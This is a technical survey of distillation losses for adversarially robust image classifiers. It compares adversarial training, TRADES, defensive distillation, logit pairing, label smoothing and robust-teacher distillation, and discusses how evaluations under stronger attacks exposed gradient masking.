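# Distillation losses for adversarial robustness: logit matching, KL to robust teachers, and softened labels compared

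## Adversarial training, distillation and the parts of a robust distillation loss

Robust distillation trains a small image classifier to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The small network, called the student, learns from the outputs of a larger network, called the teacher, that already withstands such images. The method combines adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it, with knowledge distillation, in which one network trains on the class probabilities that another predicts. Researchers have proposed many variants since 2020, and most differ in the loss function, the formula whose value training reduces.

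Phones and vehicles need small networks because they have little memory and computing power to spare, but adversarial training works poorly on small networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Distillation is an attempt to transfer some of a large network's robustness to one that fits on the device.

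### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and showed in experiments that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data.

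Here x is the clean image, y its true label, x' the altered image and S the student. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call x' an adversarial example if S classifies x correctly, S assigns x' a class other than y, and x' lies within a distance ε of x. The distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is usually 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255.

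*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. Tiny changes to each input can therefore add up to a large change in the score when n is large, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are linear enough for the same approach to work, and turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with a large ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting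 images. A network of the same kind trained on such images misclassified 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride a:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x'_t + a\cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x'_t)\big)\Big)$$

CE is cross-entropy. For a single true label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that S gives to that label. Π moves the image back inside the ε limit whenever a step leaves it. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps.

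Classifiers in this field are measured by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. A defence can then look robust through gradient masking, in which the gradients stop guiding the attack although adversarial examples remain.

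Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, is also gradient-based, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models, 13 had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

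AutoAttack has since become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 entries there for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at the 8/255 limit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the top entry is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large network. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, give its AutoAttack accuracy as 73.71%. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, got only 45.83% from ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18, a common choice of student. The two networks differ in training recipe as well as size, so the gap overstates the effect of size alone, but it gives an idea of how much a student might gain.

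### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x')\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the altered image on which the current network does worst. The outer part adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on that image. In practice, each training step runs a short PGD attack on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images as fixed training data. Because this changes the weights, the next batch needs a new attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that this takes more than ten times as much computation as normal training.

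PGD finds an x' with high loss but doesn't prove that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) still calls adversarial training the most effective empirical defence, though it is prone to robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

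Making a network robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into the natural error, on images that the network gets wrong even without an attack, and the boundary error, on images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. They also gave a simple example in which the two errors conflict sharply. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label flips every ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every attacked one, since every input lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, attacked or not, so its robust error is lower.

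Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and q over the same classes, KL(p‖q) is the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i), and it is zero only when p and q are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images, and it does not use the true label. Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term for a general loss, but the KL form is the one in common use.

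The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18, with perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255), raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.68% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. On a larger WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with β = 6 reached 56.61% under the same attack, against 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was a little over two points lower. Zi and colleagues later used a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as a teacher and also measured it with AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 56.61% under PGD-20 and 53.08% under AutoAttack, so figures from different attacks are not directly comparable.

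When x' = x, the two predictions are identical, so the divergence in the inner loss is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. A search that started from the clean image would never move, so TRADES adds a little random noise to x before the first step.

Zi and colleagues interpret TRADES as a kind of distillation in which the network is its own teacher. Its prediction on the clean input, S(x), serves as a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses a hard label, which puts all the probability on one class. This interpretation raises the question of what happens when a better network supplies the soft label.

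### Distillation and temperature

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the standard account of distillation. A trained classifier assigns some probability to every wrong class, and these small probabilities carry information that hard labels omit. In the paper's example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but much more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

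The trouble is that a confident network's wrong-class probabilities may be tiny. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio is informative, but numbers of that size hardly affect the loss. Their solution was to soften the probabilities. A network first computes a score for each class, its logit z_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation divides the logits by a temperature τ first:

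$$p_i^{\tau}=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. Teacher and student use the same τ during training, and the student goes back to τ = 1 afterwards. With T for the teacher, the usual loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

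where α divides the weight between the true label and the teacher.

The factor τ² keeps the teacher's influence from shrinking as the temperature τ rises. The gradient of the KL term on a student logit is the difference between the student's and the teacher's softened probabilities, divided by τ. At high temperatures that difference also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ, because all the probabilities approach the same value. The gradient therefore falls off roughly as 1/τ², which the factor τ² offsets.

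Distillation can improve ordinary accuracy substantially. In a test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that at τ = 1 the two terms of the loss are together equivalent to cross-entropy against a single mixed target, (1−α)y + αT(x). Label smoothing, a common regulariser that moves a fixed share of the target probability from the true class evenly to all classes, is the case in which the teacher gives every class the same probability for every image. It therefore softens the labels without a teacher's information about which classes resemble each other.

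### The four choices in a robust distillation loss

Adversarial distillation uses a robust teacher's predictions in min-max training, either instead of the true labels or alongside them. Designing such a loss involves four choices.

The first part of the loss is the target for the student's output on x'. It can be the hard label, a smoothed label, or the probabilities of an adversarially trained model, which Zi and colleagues call robust soft labels. It can also be the teacher's raw logits or the way the teacher's output changes with the input. Many losses combine several targets.

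The teacher can take either x or x' as input. The clean prediction T(x) does not depend on the attack, so one pass through the teacher per image is enough. The perturbed prediction T(x') shows how the teacher responds to the image that the student has difficulty classifying. But the attack usually builds x' against the student, and the teacher's prediction on it is not guaranteed to be good. T(x') also takes more computation, especially when the attack has to compute gradients through a large teacher at every step. Lee and Chung, in their 2025 paper, replaced these repeated gradient computations with a linear approximation of the teacher around x, which made the search for x' almost four times as fast.

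Next there is the distance between the student's output and the target. KL and cross-entropy compare probabilities, while squared error usually compares logits.

The remaining part is the loss that drives the inner search, which can differ from the loss that the weights minimise. The general algorithm in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the loss and labels for the attack separately from those for training. An attack on cross-entropy with y searches for an image that lowers the student's probability for the true class, while an attack on KL(T(x)‖S(x')) searches for one on which the student departs from the teacher, whichever classes are involved.

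Adversarially robust distillation (ARD, 2020), robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD, 2021) and AdaAD (2023) are three widely used methods. The comparison below shows how these methods, standard adversarial training and TRADES treat the student's prediction on x', in the notation of Lee and Chung's 2025 paper.

| Method | Target for S(x') | Teacher's input | Distance | Loss in the inner search |
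|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | y | no teacher | cross-entropy | CE(y, S(x')) |
| TRADES | S(x) | x, with the student as its own teacher | KL | KL(S(x)‖S(x')) |
| ARD | T(x) | x | KL | CE(y, S(x')) |
| RSLAD | T(x) | x | KL | KL(T(x)‖S(x')) |
| AdaAD | T(x') | x' | KL | KL(T(x')‖S(x')) |

ARD and RSLAD use the same target, teacher input and distance for x', but they search for x' differently. They also differ in the loss term for clean images, where ARD uses the true label and RSLAD uses the teacher's prediction. Comparing the two methods as published therefore changes two things at once, and most comparisons in this literature have the same problem.

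### KL and soft-label cross-entropy give the same gradient

Some apparent differences between losses are not differences at all. Let t be a fixed target with probabilities t_i, and let s be the student's probabilities on x'. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)=\sum_i t_i\log t_i-\sum_i t_i\log s_i=\mathrm{CE}(t,s)-H(t)$$

where H(t) is the entropy of the target, a measure of how spread out it is. The student's weights do not appear in H(t), so training cannot change it. The two losses differ by a constant and have the same gradient.

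That gradient is very simple. At τ = 1 the logarithm of s_i is z_i minus the logarithm of the sum of all e^{z_j}. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to one logit z_k gives −t_k from the first part and s_k from the second, because the target probabilities add up to one. Hence

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)=s_k-t_k$$

which is the student's probability minus the target's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state this as a proposition. Their aim is a student whose robustness a verification program can prove, and they use the result to show that distilling T(x) into S(x') is adversarial training with the teacher's soft labels in place of hard ones.

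KL and cross-entropy are equivalent for training only when the target is fixed, which makes the entropy term constant. In TRADES, the target S(x) comes from the network being trained, and the weight update differentiates through both predictions, so the entropy term varies. In AdaAD's search, the teacher's prediction T(x') changes as the attack changes x', so a search on KL can take a different path from a search on cross-entropy. Once the attack has finished, x' is fixed and the equivalence holds again for the student's update. Reversing the arguments to KL(S‖T) gives a different loss with a different gradient.

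### One image, three labels

An example with invented numbers shows how the target affects the gradient. A student receives a perturbed photograph of a cat and assigns the classes cat, dog, deer and truck the probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). The target could be the hard label, the same label smoothed by 0.2, or a robust teacher's prediction. In each case, the gradient on the logits is the student's probabilities minus the target.

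| Target | Target probabilities (cat, dog, deer, truck) | Gradient on the student's logits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.50, +0.30, +0.15, +0.05) |
| Smoothed label | (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.35, +0.25, +0.10, 0.00) |
| Robust teacher's label | (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02) | (−0.10, 0.00, +0.07, +0.03) |

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry raises a logit and a positive entry lowers it. All three targets raise the cat logit, the hard label five times as strongly as the teacher's. Smoothing pushes the dog logit down almost as strongly as the hard label does, because the smoothed label gives every wrong class the same 0.05. The teacher's label leaves the dog logit unchanged because the student already gives the dog the target probability of 0.30. (In a single small step the dog's probability would still dip slightly, since a higher cat logit takes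 a larger share of the total, but the next step would pull it back.) Smoothing leaves the truck logit unchanged at a probability of 0.05, while the teacher's label pushes it down to bring the probability towards 0.02.

With the same numbers and natural logarithms, the cross-entropy between the teacher's label and the student is about 0.989 and the KL divergence is about 0.041. The difference, 0.948, is the entropy of the teacher's label, which confirms the equivalence.

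The targets also differ in how far apart they push the logits. Melis and colleagues show that under a soft label, the gap between two logits that minimizes the loss is the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities. For cat over dog, this gap is log 2, or about 0.69, under the teacher's label, and the student is already at 0.51. Under the smoothed label it is log 17, or about 2.83. Under the hard label the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the cat logit rises above the rest. Whether keeping the dog probability at 0.30 makes a student more robust has to be tested empirically.

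The gradient also guides the attack when the inner search uses the same loss, because the search follows it uphill. With the hard label, the search moves towards image changes that lower the cat logit and raise the other three, especially the dog logit. With the teacher's clean prediction as the target, the search direction at this point depends only on the cat, deer and truck logits.

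## Label smoothing and logit pairing without a robust teacher

Softening labels adds almost no computation and needs no robust teacher, so if it were enough to make a network robust, most of adversarial distillation would be unnecessary. Between 2015 and 2020, several groups proposed defences that relied on softer labels or smaller logits, but most failed under stronger attacks. These techniques still give a small benefit when used within adversarial training.

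### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary, non-robust teacher network at a high temperature τ and recorded its probabilities for every training image. They then trained a student on those probabilities at the same τ, and set τ back to 1 for testing. The student had the same architecture as the teacher because the goal was resilience rather than compression.

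Their argument was about the gradients that attackers use. If z_l is the student's logit for class l, the derivative of its probability for class i with respect to an input value x_j is

$$\frac{\partial S_i^{\tau}(x)}{\partial x_j}=\frac{S_i^{\tau}(x)}{\tau}\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\sum_l S_l^{\tau}(x)\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big)$$

If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller, so a small change to the image should change the output less. In the first results, the success rate of an attack that alters a limited number of pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

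Papernot and colleagues themselves pointed out an oddity in their theory. The distillation loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher exactly, so perfect training would return the original, vulnerable network, and any gain had to come from imperfect training.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) observed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained at τ = 100 compensates for division by the temperature τ by making its logits about 100 times larger. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. If the true class leads another class by 5 after the division, the other class has a probability below 1% during training. At τ = 1, the lead is 500 and the probability is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero.

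An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by 100 again. With that change and two smaller ones, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced a chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images, changing 45 pixels on average. A month later, their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented new attacks that succeeded every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by 100, for reasons that remained unexplained.

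This is a clear case of gradient masking, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes it as such. The network was trained on soft labels, but the outputs an attacker faces at test time were far more confident than those of an ordinary network.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training gives x and x' the same label, but every other image of that class has the same label too. Nothing in the loss marks x' as a version of x in particular. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term that does:

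$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(S)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x)-z(x')\big\|_2^2$$

Here z(x) is the student's logit vector for x, λ sets the strength of the pairing, and the loss on the left is cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. The pairing term serves much the same purpose as the second term of TRADES, but it uses squared error on logits instead of KL on probabilities. Both terms use the network as its own teacher.

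Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9%. They used targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. On MNIST the gain was smaller, from 93.2% to 96.4%.

The ImageNet attacks had at most ten steps, which was too few. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Under a targeted attack, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it predicted the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network has, which slowed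 the attack but did not stop it.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) report in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the model that failed was trained to classify only clean images, and that x' entered the loss only through the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training, and that one model's failure does not settle whether doing so helps.

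### Clean pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they paired the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, this clean logit pairing gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on a set of house-number photographs. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising logit size directly. This method, which they called logit squeezing, did even better on MNIST. Both methods train on clean images with added random noise instead of adversarial examples, so they need far less computation than adversarial training.

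Mosbach and colleagues tested all the variants separately. Their default attack was a single run of PGD with common settings. Their strongest attack took more and larger steps, and restarted from 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limits were 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is twice the usual one, which explains the low figures for every method on that dataset.

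| Training | MNIST, default attack | MNIST, strongest attack | CIFAR-10, default attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, classifying clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on half the images | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
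| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training on all images | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing lose nearly all their accuracy under the strongest attack. On some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led the attack to a high loss, so a single run would almost certainly have missed it. Adversarial logit pairing keeps much more of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gains about three points when half the training images are perturbed and loses slightly when all of them are. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gain was real robustness or only a more distorted loss surface.

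Unlike the other variants, adversarial logit pairing trains on x'. Even when the network is trained to classify only clean images, it has to keep its output similar for x and the worst x' the attack found. Clean pairing and squeezing constrain the size of the logits, and a network can satisfy that constraint without making its output any more stable between x and x'.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, nevertheless argued that small logits account for much of what adversarial logit pairing does. Expanding the squared error gives

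$$\big\|z(x)-z(x')\big\|_2^2=\|z(x)\|_2^2-2\,z(x)^{\top}z(x')+\|z(x')\|_2^2$$

and only the middle term compares the two images. The others are logit squeezing. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When Summers and Dinneen added squeezing alone to ordinary adversarial training, they recovered slightly more than half of the improvement from pairing, measured with ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing on top of pairing only made things worse, as one would expect if pairing already contained it.

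They also tested logit pairing against stronger attacks. It kept 48.3% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps, against 45.2% for adversarial training alone. Under SPSA, which needs no gradients because it estimates its search direction from the network's outputs, logit pairing scored 46.1% and adversarial training 45.4%, a difference of seven images out of the 1,000 tested. A method that combined logit pairing with label smoothing and blended training images beat adversarial training by 2.5 points under SPSA and 5.9 under the long PGD attack, but its clean accuracy was 68.5%, against 75.8% for adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen concluded that their methods probably mask gradients to some extent but that part of the gain is real.

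### Why smaller logit gaps might help

The case for label smoothing as a defence rests on a simple estimate by Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. Suppose the true class y leads class j by z_y − z_j, and treat the logits as linear in the image. An attacker who moves every input value by ε in the most damaging direction reduces the lead by ε times the summed absolute difference between the two gradients. The smallest ε that changes the answer to j is therefore about

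$$\varepsilon_{\min}\approx\frac{z_y-z_j}{\big\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\big\|_1}$$

A robust network needs a large logit gap, a small gradient gap, or both. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both gaps, but shrinks the gradient gap much more. They then asked whether shrinking the logit gap directly would also shrink the gradients.

Label smoothing certainly shrinks the logit gap. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the loss in terms of the gaps M_i = z_y − z_i. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, it is

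$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ne y}M_i+\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the sum in front of it penalises large gaps. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) proved a more general version of this split for other ways of redistributing the probability. As in the cat example, the total of the two parts is smallest when each gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two target probabilities, which here is log(K/α − K + 1). For ten classes, that is about 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. In Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9, much as the formula predicts.

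The weak point of the argument is in the ratio. Dividing every logit by ten makes the logit gap and the gradient gap ten times smaller, and ε_min doesn't change at all. Smoothing helps only if it shrinks the gradients by more than it shrinks the gaps. (The same goes for defensive distillation, which scaled the logits up instead of down.)

Shafahi and colleagues found on MNIST that label smoothing alone did not make a network robust. It shrank the gradients, but the logit gap also collapsed, which cancelled the benefit. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0% at every level of smoothing they tried. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images helped, because smoothing then constrained the network around those images as well as at them. With strong smoothing, noise and very long training, accuracy under the same attack reached 83.60%, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training.

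In the researchers' first test on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise beat adversarial training, with 52.30% accuracy against 45.84% under PGD-20 and clean accuracy about three points higher. Stronger attacks reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 49.86% with nine random restarts and to 40.94% with 1,000 steps. The researchers acknowledged that the 1,000-step result was worse than adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, another squeezed network stayed ahead of adversarial training even after 200 steps, with 26.00% accuracy against 16.50%.

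Mosbach and colleagues used smaller CIFAR-10 networks, milder squeezing and a perturbation limit twice as large, so the failures they found are not enough reason to dismiss these results. But an eleven-point drop in accuracy when the attack runs longer is a warning sign, and AutoAttack, which would have provided a more reliable test, did not yet exist.

### What stronger attacks found about smoothing

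Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern with label smoothing and no noise. Smoothing gave a CIFAR-10 network 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, close to the 46.1% from adversarial training, with about a tenth of the computation. Its accuracy fell to 34.4% at 20 steps and 7.2% at 1,000, while adversarial training lost almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with smoothing was already down to 0.9% at ten steps.

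Fu and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the level that looked best under PGD, and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The perturbation limit was 8/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.83% | 94.74% |
| PGD-10 | 52.32% | 64.01% |
| PGD-20 | 51.24% | 74.83% |
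| MultiTargeted | 50.34% | 25.02% |
| ODI | 49.13% | 0.15% |
| PGD on an ordinary network, transferred | 85.15% | 8.15% |

The other rows show that the smoothed network's PGD-20 accuracy is worthless as a measure of robustness, even though it exceeds the 73.71% that the top RobustBench model for CIFAR-10 keeps under AutoAttack. Doubling the number of steps and halving their size weakened the attack, which suggests that small steps were getting stuck. MultiTargeted restarts the attack with a different wrong class each time. ODI restarts it from points chosen to make the network's outputs as varied as possible, and it found an adversarial example for almost every image.

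The last row is the most informative because the attacker built its images against an ordinary network, without using the smoothed one. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one with no access. When it does far worse, the network's gradients must be misleading the attack. The transferred images barely reduce the accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

Transfer results vary. When Summers and Dinneen attacked their smoothed ResNet-18 with images made against an ordinary network, it kept 66.7% accuracy. They used a smaller network and a different attack setting, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. Smoothing may give some protection against an attacker who has no access to the network, but results of 8.15% in one test and 66.7% in another are too inconsistent to rely on.

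### Smoothing inside adversarial training

Adding label smoothing to adversarial training is different, because the network still has to classify perturbed images. Masking can occur here too if the training attack is weak. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks from a distant random start. As they raised the smoothing to 0.75, its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 0% to about 75%, but this robustness was false. Most of the masking disappeared when they trained with ten attack steps instead.

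In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how label smoothing affects adversarial training with ten-step PGD. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack and RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. The perturbation limit was 8/255.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, RayS | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, RayS |
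|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.51% | 53.34% | 52.19% | 60.07% |
| 0.1 | 48.76% | 53.71% | 52.74% | 59.99% |
| 0.2 | 49.20% | 53.66% | 53.00% | 60.28% |
| 0.3 | 49.24% | 53.59% | 52.70% | 61.00% |
| 0.4 | 48.83% | 53.40% | 52.71% | 60.64% |

The best setting adds 0.7 or 0.8 points under AutoAttack without lowering clean accuracy. Under RayS, the gains are at most 0.4 points on the small network and 0.9 on the large one, and gradient masking cannot explain them because RayS doesn't use gradients. Pang and colleagues recommended smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2, advised careful evaluation because of the risk of masking, and warned that excessive smoothing reduces robustness. Their evidence for that warning is weak. On the ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 0.4 points as smoothing rose from 0.3 to 0.4 but stayed above the result for hard labels, and on the larger network it barely changed.

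These figures are a baseline for other soft labels, whether they come from a robust teacher, as in RSLAD, or from the network itself, as in self-distillation. If such labels beat hard labels by less than a point, the softness alone might explain the gain, so a fair test would include a smoothed-label control.

Smoothing also matters less than some settings that papers seldom discuss. Pang and colleagues raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 46.43% to 52.19% only by increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, both commonly used values. On the larger WideResNet-34-20, trained with the higher weight decay and a smoother activation function, smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy from 53.64% to 53.66%, and smoothing of 0.2 lowered it to 53.39%.

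## Distilling a robust teacher on clean images only

Using a robust teacher takes the least compute when the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on clean images, without running attacks during training. The loss is the ordinary distillation loss with all the weight on the teacher's term and none on the true-label term.

Defensive distillation worked in much the same way, but its teacher was not robust. With a robust teacher, the method also tests whether robustness can transfer through the teacher's outputs on clean images. The loss does not reward the student for giving stable answers around x, so any robustness the student gains must come from those outputs.

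### How much robustness transfers

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices. It has about 2.3 million weights, compared with about 11.2 million for ResNet-18 and about 46.2 million for WideResNet-34-10. They trained the students on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 30, then attacked them with PGD-20.

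| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD-20 | Student, clean | Student, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The student distilled from the non-robust teacher gains no robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also found that a robust teacher was necessary when students copy a teacher's internal features on clean images. The robust ResNet-18 passes on most of its robustness to a student with a fifth of its weights. The TRADES WideResNet is twelve points more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student is more than sixteen points less robust than the ResNet-18's student.

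The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet beat its teacher by eight points on clean images, so it was not reproducing the teacher's behaviour on the test set. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found a likely reason in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. They saved a ResNet-18 teacher at different stages of adversarial training and distilled each version on clean images. The student's robust accuracy fell from nearly 40% with the epoch-20 teacher to 0% with the epoch-200 teacher, although the later teacher was still robust.

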